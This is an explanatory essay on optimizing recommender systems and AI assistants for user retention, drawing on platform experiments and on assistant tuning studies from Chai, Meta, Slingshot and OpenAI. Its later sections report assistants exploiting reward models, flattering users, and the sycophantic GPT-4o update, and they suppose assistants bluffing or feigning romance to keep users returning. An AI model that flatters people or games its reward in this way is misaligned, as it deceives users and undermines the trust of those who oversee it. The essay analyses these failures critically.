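One of AURO's offline tests uses MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings that contains no data on return visits. Xue and colleagues therefore derived a retention reward from the ratings, giving 3 points for a five-star film and minus 1 for a one-star film. This is convenient for a benchmark, but it assumes that people return in proportion to how much they liked what they saw, an assumption that a critic of retention would want to test.

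### Training on proxies

A firm can train on a proxy instead of waiting for people to return. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the reward for recommending a show depends on whether the member plays it, finishes it and gives it a thumbs up. Clicks would be a simpler proxy, but a system optimized too heavily for them ends up promoting clickbait. Finishing a show can take weeks, so Netflix predicts the missing feedback from what the member has done so far and trains on the prediction.

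*GenRec* uses several reward models to set how much each past viewing counts in training, giving more weight to viewing that encourages members to return, explore more of the catalogue or stay engaged over time. Li and colleagues tested the system on about 10 percent of Netflix's traffic for four weeks. It improved the company's core online metric, which they don't identify, by 0.006 percent.

A proxy can predict retention well and still be a bad training target. For example, 98 percent of the assistant's users who save its answers might renew each month, compared with 92 percent of those who don't. The reason may be that people who run businesses both save more answers and stay longer. If so, a version of the assistant that gets everyone to save more will raise the proxy without changing retention. Medicine has the same problem with surrogate endpoints. Lower blood pressure is a good sign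 in a drug trial only if the drug prevents heart attacks by lowering it.

Netflix's proxies have failed in this way. According to Pan and colleagues, a better model often earns a higher proxy reward on past data but then has no effect, or a negative one, on measures of long-term satisfaction in a live test. The engineers then revise the proxy and try again. A firm can do this only if it keeps measuring the long-term outcome, so a proxy shortens the wait during training but not during evaluation.

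### A narrower outcome at Spotify

Spotify made the credit problem easier by changing the question. Instead of asking whether a recommendation keeps someone on Spotify, Maystre and colleagues ask whether it leads the listener to return to the recommended podcast. For a show she has never tried, the score is

score = P(she tries it) × (1 + expected days she returns to it)

where the system predicts the return days over the 59 days after she first listens. Suppose she has a 10 percent chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would return to it twice. Its score is 0.1 × 3, or 0.3. If she has only a 6 percent chance of trying a history series but would return nine times, its score is 0.06 × 10, or 0.6. A system that maximized first plays would recommend the interviews, while Spotify's would choose the history.

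For shows a listener already knows, the method subtracts what she would probably have done without the recommendation. Loyal listeners often return anyway, and a system credited with all those returns would use its recommendations on shows people were about to play.

The gains were much larger than those on the video platforms, although Spotify measured a narrower outcome. In the first test, the new and old methods gave different recommendations for 63 percent of users. Among those users, the new method raised listening to the recommended show over 60 days by 81 percent and the number of days they played it by 32 percent, but fewer people tried the show. A second test changed one row of recommendations on the home screen for nine weeks. Listening to all podcasts rose by 1.7 percent in the eighth week, and the effect had been growing for weeks, so a short test would have understated it.

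Waiting 60 days to learn about a show is awkward when the show is new. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a follow-up to this work, updates the estimate as partial feedback comes in. It reports 7 percent more active days over 60 days per recommendation shown, again with slightly fewer first plays.

These are among the best results for the long-term approach, since a system that maximized first plays would have missed the shows people went on to follow.

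### How Pinterest chooses its proxies

Pinterest users save images, called Pins, of things like recipes, outfits and furniture, and some of them come back to look at what they saved. These revisits are a natural candidate for a proxy. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) trains a ranking model to predict whether a user will save a Pin and then revisit it. This ties the return to a particular item, since a person who reopens a ramen recipe six days after saving it has probably come back at least partly for the recipe.

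Pinterest's engineers had to choose which revisits to count. About 9 percent of saves lead to a click on the saved Pin within a week, usually in the first few days. Scrolling past a saved Pin is more common but is weaker evidence of intent, so it counts only on the day of the save. The model learns to predict this combined signal along with ordinary clicks and saves, and Pinterest adds the prediction to each Pin's ranking score.

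In a two-month test with 24 million users, the method raised the number of active users by 0.1 percent. The same gain across the more than 500 million people who use that part of Pinterest would mean about half a million more active users. The case for choosing this proxy was weaker, because although people who revisited sooner were active on more days over the next month, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that more active people may simply come back sooner. The causal evidence that the ranking change brought people back comes from the two-month test.

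Pinterest has since built a general procedure for finding proxies, which Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They start with people who were active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks, and look for behaviours that distinguish the roughly 4 percent who go on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. A candidate behaviour must predict that change, be visible during the session or soon after, and still add information when the model already includes the other candidates.

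The procedure starts with 174 measures of activity, such as clicks, saves and searches, and combines them into about a thousand measures. Raw counts are misleading because people who scroll through more Pins click on more of them. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each count by the number of Pins the person saw and compare the result with that person's recent habits. After this correction, clicks and shallow browsing across many topics predicted less activity instead of more. Saving Pins and following one related Pin to the next still predicted more activity.

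Given two users, only one of whom will become much more active, the resulting model identifies that user 65 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Pinterest turned the findings into several rewards. One gives a recommendation credit for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the session, with less credit for later ones. Another penalizes Pins that people open and abandon almost immediately. A third doubles the training weight of a Pin a user engages with if it is unlike anything she has shown interest in before. These changes raised several measures of activity, mostly by a few tenths of a percent. In one test, the reward for deeper sessions raised weekly active users by 0.1 percent.

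When the penalty for abandoned Pins first launched, it applied to any Pin that a user closed within one second without doing anything further. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed that retention was getting worse among less active users, for whom half a second was the better cutoff. The engineers gave the two groups different thresholds, and the trend turned positive for both. They caught the problem because they looked at the groups separately and kept measuring, and because the users it harmed became less active.

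Pinterest's work on return visits also leads back to session length. Wang and colleagues find that deeper actions go with longer sessions and that people return sooner after longer sessions, by about 2.2 hours at the median when a session lasts more than five minutes. They present this as an association, not a proven cause, but they still count more time spent as a success. A "successful session" is one in which the user saves, searches, opens a Pin or takes some other listed action. They call the chain of related Pins a "rabbit hole". OpenAI, by contrast, has said that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. Both companies look at return visits, but a firm that screens for whatever predicts them may conclude that it should keep people longer.

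### Asking people if they will come back

Meta has tried a more direct approach. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked people on a large social media platform how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this". The five possible answers ranged from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The question appeared at random right after videos, including ones people had skipped, so that the answers wouldn't come only from people who had enjoyed what they saw.

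The team collected 63,708 responses in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025 and reweighted them to correct for differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't. It compared the question about returning with two others, about how well a video matched the person's interests and whether it had been worth their time. Answers to the question about returning predicted next-day retention better than answers to either of the others, and better than clicks, likes and other engagement signals. They were especially useful for people with little history on the platform.

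Meta can't ask everyone about every video, so it trained a model to predict people's survey answers and used the predictions to adjust the final ranking. In a 14-day A/B test, the adjustment improved retention, engagement and the quality of the content people saw.

The paper's subtitle refers to capturing "long-term user value", but the paper validates its measure on whether people returned the next day. Predicting next-day visits is useful to the platform, but it can't show that someone will still be using it in a year.

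The wording of the question is a second problem, because someone who is trying to cut down on late-night videos can honestly answer that she is very likely to return for more. Asking whether a video was worth her time would at least let her object. Answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63, so they overlap a good deal but are not interchangeable. The average correlation was 0.69 for videos about motivation, learning and do-it-yourself projects, and 0.51 for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion. A firm that picks its survey question by how well it predicts return visits will favour the one about returning, even for topics where the answers differ most from what people thought was worth watching.

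### What counts as success

For each of these studies, the table lists the main long-term outcome and the signal in its method or results that comes closest to a user's own judgment.

| Study | Main long-term outcome | Closest signal to a user's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Visits and retention over more than 100 days | Likes and follows |
| Xue and colleagues | Seven-day retention | Likes and dislikes |
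| Liu and colleagues | Next-day retention | Likes, in a simulator |
| Maystre and colleagues | Listening over about two months | Returning to a chosen show |
| Jiang and colleagues | Active users in a two-month test | Reopening a saved Pin |
| Wang and colleagues | Activity over about a month | Hiding or reporting a Pin |
| Li and colleagues | Netflix's core metric over four weeks | Thumbs up |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | Next-day retention | Whether a video was worth their time |

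The studies' main outcomes measure what people do on the platform, not how it affects their lives. A reopened recipe may mean that someone cooked dinner, and a podcast may have taught its listener some history, but the studies count the reopening and the listening. The ethics statement in *AURO* covers data anonymity but doesn't discuss whether bringing people back more often is good for them.

The signals in the right-hand column come closer, and some would register a user's annoyance. But they all record a reaction to a particular item, usually within moments of seeing it, so they can miss the regret of a person who liked every video she watched between midnight and two in the morning but wishes she had gone to bed.

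Liu and colleagues explain why training on clicks is not enough with the example of addictive content, which a system trained on clicks may recommend repeatedly even though users soon lose their fondness for it. Training on return visits corrects that mistake, because people who tire of the content stop coming back. But it would also reward a system for finding more addictive content that people don't tire of.

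The firms' experiments are large enough to detect a change of a few hundredths of a percent in how many people return the next day. They could also detect a small change in how many people say they regret the time they spent, if the firms asked enough of them.

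## What long platform experiments show retention does and does not catch

Tom Cunningham, a former Facebook employee and the lead author of the workshop paper on ranking signals, says social media companies were pursuing long-run retention years before anyone proposed it for AI assistants. By his account, they rank posts by how likely each user is to click, comment or share because experiments showed that this ranking keeps people on the platform. He says executives would give up a lot of engagement for a gain in retention, and that teams get short-term engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure.

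If he is right, judging an assistant by retention changes the measurement more than the goal. Firms that already wanted people to stay for years built the feeds that critics of session engagement complain about. Some of those firms ran experiments long enough to show which harms eventually reduced users' time or visits and which didn't. Most of the published results date from 2012 to 2020 and concern feeds or search pages, so they are better evidence of how the objective worked in the past than of how it will work for assistants.

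Cunningham's account rests largely on what he saw from the inside, although the public evidence fits it. He points out that most listed platforms give investors a single non-financial figure each quarter, the number of active users. Cunningham and colleagues also collect experiments in which platforms gave some people a roughly chronological feed. In 2020, this cut the time people spent on Facebook by 20 percent and on Instagram by 10 percent, on average over three months. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. Several platforms told the workshop that retention fell as well, and that it stayed lower for months or years. (The ordinary feeds in these comparisons also used quality filters and other signals, so predicted engagement can't take all the credit.)

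Jonathan Stray, another of the workshop paper's authors, told Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* that there is a pretty good argument that someone who returns to a product for months or years is getting something out of it. The experiments partly support this view.

### Damage that showed up with time

The clearest case for measuring long-term effects comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that made Bing show very poor results to users in one experiment. Queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. People had to search again, and they clicked on more ads because the poor results made the ads look more relevant by comparison. Bing's top executives tracked its share of all searches and its revenue per search,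 so the bug looked like a success by the company's own goals.

Kohavi and colleagues found the fault by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Total queries equal the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session. An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't be used to compare the two versions. Queries per session is ambiguous, because it goes up when people struggle and down when they give up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of the measure it uses to judge experiments. If bad results cut someone's monthly sessions from ten to nine but raise their queries per session from 2 to 2.5, their total queries rise from 20 to 22.5 even though their sessions fall by a tenth.

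The paper recommends lifetime value as the guiding principle for choosing such measures, which makes it an early statement of the proposal. But it doesn't track whether users of the broken version left. It argues that they would eventually come to prefer a competitor and leave, as shoppers do when a store raises its prices. Bing's users could easily switch to Google, but the argument is weaker for a product that people can't easily replace.

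In February 2018, a Facebook researcher all but turned off the ranking of posts for 0.05 percent of users. Engagement fell and people hid 50 percent more posts, yet the company made more money from those users, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). Turning off the ranking would have looked like an improvement if the test had been judged by revenue alone.

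Google measured a slower kind of damage called "ads blindness", in which people who keep seeing poor ads learn over months to ignore ads in general. An ordinary long test can't easily separate this from the immediate effect of showing different ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, solved this by adding a final stage. For about three months, one group of users gets more ads, for example, while the other gets the usual number. Then both groups get identical ads. If the first group still clicks less, the difference must come from what its users learned during those months.

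This method gives no results until the treatment ends, so the team also compared the long-exposed group each day with people who got the extra ads for only that day. Both groups saw the same ads on the same date and differed only in what they were used to.

Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click drifted towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had been seeing. Google used the findings to build a measure that predicts the long-term effect from short-term data, and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business. Ads blindness affects the margin, m, in the lifetime value formula, so it would change lifetime value but not retention if everyone kept searching as often as before.

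Facebook and YouTube also found that filtering out poor content could reduce activity at first but increase it in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues describe a random group of Facebook users whose feeds had fewer quality filters than everyone else's. The most important of the missing filters targeted clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertising. After a month, this group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, it was less active. Because the experiment removed several filters together, it measured only their combined effect. Some filters may have reduced activity throughout, while others increased it enough to make up for the loss.

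At YouTube, the harmful content was sensational, tabloid-style video. Demoting it reduced watch time by 0.5 percent after three weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but by three months watch time had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. YouTube itself reports only an increase of 0.5 percent over two and a half months. Both accounts concern watch time, so they show the benefit of waiting more directly than the benefit of measuring retention. An earlier change is more relevant to retention. In 2012, YouTube began to rank videos by how long people watched as well as by clicks, and views immediately fell by 20 percent, but retention rose in the long run.

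In an even longer test, which ran for a year, Facebook sent some users only a few of the most relevant notifications. They visited less at first, but a team of its data scientists kept the test going because they suspected that happier users would eventually come back more. Visits gradually recovered and ended higher than those of people who got the usual number of notifications (*Analytics at Meta*, 2023). Instagram also sent far fewer notifications, choosing those that changed what people did instead of those they were most likely to click, and engagement did not decline, according to Meta (2022).

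### How long a firm has to wait

The corrections took between a few months and two years to appear. A team that judged the same changes after two or three weeks would probably have kept the tabloid videos, dropped the quality filters and gone on sending all the notifications. Many of the training methods that recommender companies use define retention as a return within a day or a week. Over that period, retention may miss many of the same problems as the engagement measures it replaces.

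Firms sometimes wait longer. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, uses a Facebook holdout that the researchers came across by chance for a nine-year experiment on how ads affect users' welfare. But few product teams can put off a decision for years. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade people that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years, when nobody knows what will be good by then.

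A company may also fail to act on a result it already has. In January 2024, a year after the notification findings circulated, nearly every major social media app was sending more notifications than it had the previous July, according to Wall Street Journal data in The Donut's *Social media is trying harder to get your attention* (2024). Instagram's had increased the most. Better targeting could explain some of this, since a count of notifications doesn't show how many people found them useful. A team that needed growth that quarter may also have sent more because notifications work immediately.

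### Content that people came back for

Even a long experiment won't show a drop in retention if the harm never puts users off. Cunningham writes that retention often falls when platforms reduce "sensitive" content, his term for content that might be offensive or corrosive, such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics. This is one of his most important claims and one of the hardest to check, because the experiments behind it are mostly private. He cites an academic experiment in which hiding the most toxic 7 percent of posts on Facebook reduced the amount people read by 20 percent, but he finds the size of that effect odd.

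The best public example is a series of experiments that Facebook's staff called "P(Bad for the World)". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes them, drawing on internal documents. Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that they were more likely to answer "bad" for posts with a large audience. Engineers then trained a model to predict that answer and demoted the posts it flagged. This reduced the amount of objectionable content people saw, but they also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary described the results as good except for the "decrease in sessions", which led the team to try a different approach.

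In the second version, the model demoted a larger set of posts but pushed each of them down less. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, while sessions and time spent held steady. Facebook approved this version. In effect, the company reduced the harm as far as it could without making people open the app less often. A spokesman said Facebook never changes its feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

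The stronger version did worse on how often people open the product, which is very close to the measure Bing had adopted to protect its users. That measure worked for Bing because bad search results annoy the person searching, but people may keep opening a product that shows them posts that are bad for the world if those are the posts they want.

This example is limited, though, because Roose and colleagues don't say how far sessions fell or how long the test ran. The results of Facebook's quality filters also looked bad after a month, so the stronger demotion might have helped in the long run. Nobody outside the company can tell, and a team that drops a change because sessions fell won't learn whether they would have recovered.

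YouTube disputes that such content is good for business. It says that "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, are no more engaging than others on average, that most viewers don't want them recommended and that many advertisers avoid them. Yet after YouTube began demoting these videos in 2019, the time Americans spent watching recommended ones from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70 percent. Recommendations based on clicks, watch time and surveys had evidently been steering a fair number of people towards them.

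The two facts are compatible because a personalized system can recommend a video to the few people who like it, even if most people wouldn't. YouTube concedes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but says it still doesn't want to recommend such videos. For news and information, it lets human evaluators' judgments of accuracy override viewers' behaviour and ratings.

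Platforms have therefore never relied on retention alone. Cunningham estimates that content moderation often makes up about 5 percent of their total costs, although the effect of sensitive content on retention is typically around 0.1 percent or less. Some of the people who make these decisions feel a moral duty not to spread harmful material, and they also face pressure from advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press. An assistant trained on retention alone would have no equivalent of that duty or those pressures.

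### Cunningham's table

Cunningham summarizes his argument in a table of how five properties of a post are related. Retention is the effect of seeing the post on whether the user is still using the platform much later. Engagement is the predicted chance of a click, comment or share. Quality covers things a third party could judge, such as whether a headline is misleading. Stated preference is the user's answer to questions such as whether she wants to see more posts like this one. A plus means that posts high in one property tend to be high in the other, a minus means they tend to be low in the other, and a zero means there is no consistent link.

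| | Engagement | Quality | Sensitivity | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | + | + | 0 | + |
| Engagement | | − | + | + |
| Quality | | | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | | | | + |

The signs summarize one insider's reading of many experiments, not a single dataset, and some are milder than his text. He writes that reducing sensitive content often hurts retention, which would suggest a plus in the top row instead of a zero. He also notes that people often rate misinformation as informative and worth their time, which would suggest a minus in the cell for quality and stated preference.

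The top two rows show that a feed ranked by engagement favours low-quality and sensitive posts, while one ranked by retention would favour high-quality posts and neither promote nor penalise sensitive ones. Switching from engagement to retention should therefore fix the clickbait and stop rewarding hate speech, without penalising it.

In practice, the switch would probably achieve less than that, because the platform would have to rank posts by a prediction of retention. If each property follows a bell curve and has a standard deviation of 1, Cunningham's formula for predicting retention (r) from engagement (e) and quality (q) is

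E[r | e, q] = [(ρₑ − γρ_q)·e + (ρ_q − γρₑ)·q] / (1 − γ²)

Here ρₑ is the correlation between engagement and retention, ρ_q the correlation between quality and retention, and γ the correlation between engagement and quality. If these are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2 (invented values with the same signs as in the table), predicted retention is about 0.48e + 0.40q. Suppose also that sensitivity has a correlation of 0.3 with engagement and none with quality or retention. If the feed shows the top tenth of available posts, their averages, in standard deviations from the mean of all available posts, are as follows.

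| Feed ranked by | Retention | Quality | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted engagement | +0.70 | −0.35 | +0.53 |
| Predicted retention | +0.98 | +0.94 | +0.45 |

Quality improves greatly, and the platform keeps more of its users. But the feed has nearly as many sensitive posts as before, even though they do nothing for retention in this example, because the prediction still depends on engagement. The platform could bring sensitivity down to the average by measuring it and including it in the prediction. It would need a reason other than retention to bring sensitivity below the average.

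The experiments and the table support a rough rule that retention catches what disappoints the user and misses what the user doesn't mind or what falls on someone else. Clickbait, useless search results and pointless notifications waste the time of the person who decides whether to come back. A false story that flatters its reader may never disappoint him, because he may never learn that it was false. A post that abuses a third person hurts that person, not the reader who enjoys it.

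An A/B test of a feed is likely to miss harm that one user does to another, even when the victim leaves the platform. Someone driven away by abuse is equally likely to be in either group, whichever feed encouraged the abuser. The platform would lose users, but no experiment of this kind would show that the ranking caused the loss. Cunningham and colleagues make the general point about the chronological-feed experiments, which measured effects on viewers but not on their peers or on the people who produce the posts.

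### A test from outside the platforms

Most of this evidence comes from the companies, through papers, leaks and former staff. A newer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran without their cooperation. It recruited 9,386 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 presidential election, the extension left some people's feeds unchanged and gave the others one of five alternative versions. One version promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

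Taken together, the alternatives made people slightly less hostile to the other party. The gap between how warmly they felt towards their own side and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as it grows in two and a half years in the United States, on average. Time on the platforms fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X.

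The result for X is evidence against the simple claim that a calmer feed necessarily reduces the time people spend on a platform. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms can still do more good without losing business. The zero in Cunningham's table may similarly be an average across platforms, with divisive posts keeping people on some and putting them off others.

The study is a limited test of retention because it measured active time, not whether people stayed, and because its extension worked only on desktop computers, while most social media use happens on phones. Stray and colleagues think six months was enough for people to settle into new habits, because industry experience suggests that this takes about three months. Facebook's notification test suggests it can take longer.

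Participants became less politically hostile but rated their experiences on the platforms slightly worse, mainly when their feeds had extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The feed that promoted compassion and demoted insults reduced hostility without a significant drop in ratings. A firm that asked only whether people liked their feeds would have counted the extra news as a mistake, although it reduced hostility about as much as any of the alternatives. To detect that reduction, the researchers had to ask people how they felt about supporters of the other party.

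## How assistants have been tuned on return visits

Companies have tried three ways to tune an assistant so that people return to it. They can draft several replies to the same message and show the user the one that scores best. They can train the model until high-scoring replies become its normal style. Or they can release finished versions to live users, without scoring individual replies, and keep the version people come back to. These methods differ greatly in how strongly they shape the assistant's behavior, and each can reward or penalize the wrong part of a long conversation.

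### Picking the best of four replies

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe an early attempt to keep users coming back to such a chatbot. They started with an open language model tuned on novels, because tuning it on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a much smaller reward model to score its replies, without changing the language model itself. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

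Paying people to label replies is slow, so Chai took its labels from what users had done in 50 million stretches of conversation. One reward model learned to predict whether the user would keep talking. Its training data labeled the last reply or two before a user left as bad and all earlier replies as good. A second learned to predict whether the user would press the button to get a different reply. A third counted a reply as good only if the user kept talking and did not press that button.

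Chai then tested each reward model on a separate group of about 10,000 new users for thirty days. The table compares these groups with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What counts as a good reply | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

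In their abstract, Irvine and colleagues say their approach made conversations up to 70 percent longer and that this raised retention by more than 30 percent. But in their table, the reward model behind the 30 percent gain lengthened conversations by only 17 percent, and the model that lengthened them most had the smallest effect on retention. Avoiding replies that users disliked retained more of them than prolonging conversations did.

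This is good evidence for judging a chatbot by retention instead of session length, because a team that looked only at length would have picked the weakest of the three. Chai came close to that mistake, since it normally ran the thirty-day test only on reward models that had beaten the previous best on conversation length. But the evidence is limited to one companion app and one old model, and the paper gives only relative changes. A 30 percent gain could mean that 13 users in 100 were still active instead of 10, or 2.6 instead of 2.

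All the labels came from events within a session, so none recorded whether a user came back. Chai used retention only to compare the finished systems. The "keeps talking" label also treats a departure as entirely the fault of the last replies. Suppose Nadia tells a Chai character about an argument with a client, gets a sensible suggestion and leaves to phone him. Chai's method would label the suggestion a failure. Irvine and colleagues tried marking the last one, two, four or eight replies as failures, and found that two worked best for lengthening conversations. But whatever the number, the method can't distinguish a user who left because she was bored from one who left because she had what she needed.

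Choosing the best of four drafts puts only mild pressure on the chatbot's behaviour. It can make any given reply at most four times as likely as before, so a habit the chatbot almost never shows will stay rare. A firm can increase the pressure by generating more drafts. Going from four to sixteen lengthened conversations by nearly 14 percent and took about four times as much computation.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) later tested a mixture of three small models, with one picked at random to write each reply (*Blending Is All You Need*). Over a month, the mixture kept more of Chai's users than OpenAI's far larger GPT-3.5. One of the three models, tested alone, had lower retention than the mixture at first but lost users more slowly, so the length of a test can affect which version looks better. Lu and colleagues also note that retention may not match their main objective, the average time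 a visitor spends, which is again session engagement.

### Training on hearts

A user of Meta's AI assistant can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts as a training signal partly because people who gave them tended to come back. New users had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week when the share of replies they hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher. For the same difference in thumbs up, the odds were 5 percent higher. Han and colleagues also considered retention as a signal, but warned that such long-term outcomes can be much harder to model.

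Researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it, to predict whether the user would give the reply a heart. They then trained three versions of the assistant. All three used the same reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight on hearts was zero in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. In a live test, the second version received 9.7 percent more hearts than the first, and the third received 28 percent more. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4 percent for the second version and 16 percent for the third. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

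Meta trained two versions of an assistant to earn heart reactions, which correlated with return visits, but the training made them more likely to say goodbye. People often give a heart as they sign off, and replies containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. In the version trained hardest on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 percent to 2.8 percent. That version sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. In another example, the assistant answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

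Even if hearts caused people to return, the gain would have been tiny. A 28 percent increase took hearts from 0.1 percent of replies to 0.128 percent. At the rate in Meta's data, that would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02 percent, and a 16 percent fall in helpfulness could easily lower them by more. The live test counted hearts but not returns, so it doesn't show whether retention rose or fell. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

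Another Meta team, which builds the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, decided not to train directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind those characters. The main reward came from trained annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging. The team used predictions of user behaviour, such as a thumbs up or a reply within ten minutes, only to help choose examples for the model to imitate.

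Their reasons concern misplaced credit. Users tend to skip the thumbs up on a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that the question made possible, so a reward model trained on thumbs favours long answers over useful questions. Users also give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when the assistant is often flattering them, so the flattery gets the credit. A reply may score well just because the user was already pleased. Chai's labels penalised the last replies in a conversation, while these signals reward them, in both cases mainly because they came last.

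Nie and colleagues tested each public version for seven days. One of their two measures, engagement breadth, averages how much of that week each person was active, so it captures return visits over a short period. Seven of the eight versions improved engagement, and the best raised breadth by 8.8 percent. The exception, version 12, won more than 70 percent of comparisons with its predecessor when a reward model scored the replies, but among real users breadth hardly changed and activity per active user fell by 2.9 percent. Version 12 also used far more emojis. The team concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors too much, and it now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

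The live test worked well here because the fault made people use the product less within a week, but it would have missed a fault that people enjoyed. Nie and colleagues also monitored refusals, lecturing, emojis and sentiment, but none of the measures they list as most significant covers flattery.

### Selection by launch test

A firm can tune an assistant on retention without training on it. Most updates change more than the engineers intended. A new line in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, may be meant for a rare case but can affect every reply. If the firm releases only the updates that hold return visits steady or raise them, it discards accidental changes that put people off and, over many updates, accumulates ones that bring them back.

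Some of the surviving changes will be real improvements, such as more accurate answers. But an assistant might also keep people by agreeing with them more readily, by adding a tempting question to a finished answer, or by bluffing when it doesn't know something so that they don't try a competitor. A lonely user may come back more often if the assistant plays along with the idea that they are a couple. All of these changes would look the same in the test results.

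A/B tests on their own have probably done little to shape how assistants behave, because a decision to release an update or not conveys at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A firm that makes fifty such decisions a year gets at most fifty bits. Meta's training run on hearts, by comparison, involved more than a million choices of the best reply out of four, each conveying up to two bits, although only some of those choices were about hearts. A single test can still matter a great deal when training has already produced versions that behave very differently and the test decides which version hundreds of millions of people get.

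Selection also gets faster if software writes the candidate prompts. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes how Slingshot AI did this with Ash, its mental-health chatbot. In each round, a team of AI agents studied recent conversations and wrote new system prompts. Clinicians reviewed them, and the company then tested up to three against the current prompt for about 48 hours. It kept the prompt with the highest share of users returning the next day, provided that prompt passed checks for safety and flattery. A run of the agents took about an hour and cost $66 on average.

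Over eight rounds, the measured gains in next-day return add up to 29.4 percent. That figure is too high, because the prompt with the best result in a round often did well partly by chance. After correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues estimate a gain of 13.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 4.4 to 22.7. Only two of the eight tests would have been convincing on their own. A company can evidently change a chatbot a good deal through a series of tests that are each too small to prove much.

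Some of the changes seem good for users. The final prompt tells Ash to stay with a practical problem when someone brings one, rather than look for deeper feelings behind it. A prompt labelled "Honest over agreeable" won the fifth round, one of the two clear results, so return visits don't always favour flattery. But in the fourth round, a prompt meant to make Ash briefer did acceptably on retention while 13.8 percent of its messages were sycophantic, against 2.7 percent under the current prompt. Slingshot blocked it because of a separate check on flattery, and would have had no reason to reject it on retention alone.

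Zhu and colleagues defend next-day return as an adequate proxy because people who use Ash more also improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. Ash may cause that improvement, or people who are getting better may find it easier to keep using it. The team accepts that lasting effects on mental health appear too slowly to guide each change. They kept no holdout on the original prompt because company policy forbids leaving users on a prompt that staff are convinced is worse. The policy is humane, but without a holdout nobody can check whether eight rounds of gains in next-day return led people to keep using Ash for months or to feel better.

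### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. It involved both a training signal from users and a launch test, and there are two main accounts of it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses a model update launched a week earlier. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As well as flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

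By OpenAI's account, most of the checks before launch looked good. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI says hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of its launch evaluations measured it. The company went ahead on the basis of the test results despite the testers' unease, and says this was the wrong call.

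OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model. It has since said it will treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good.

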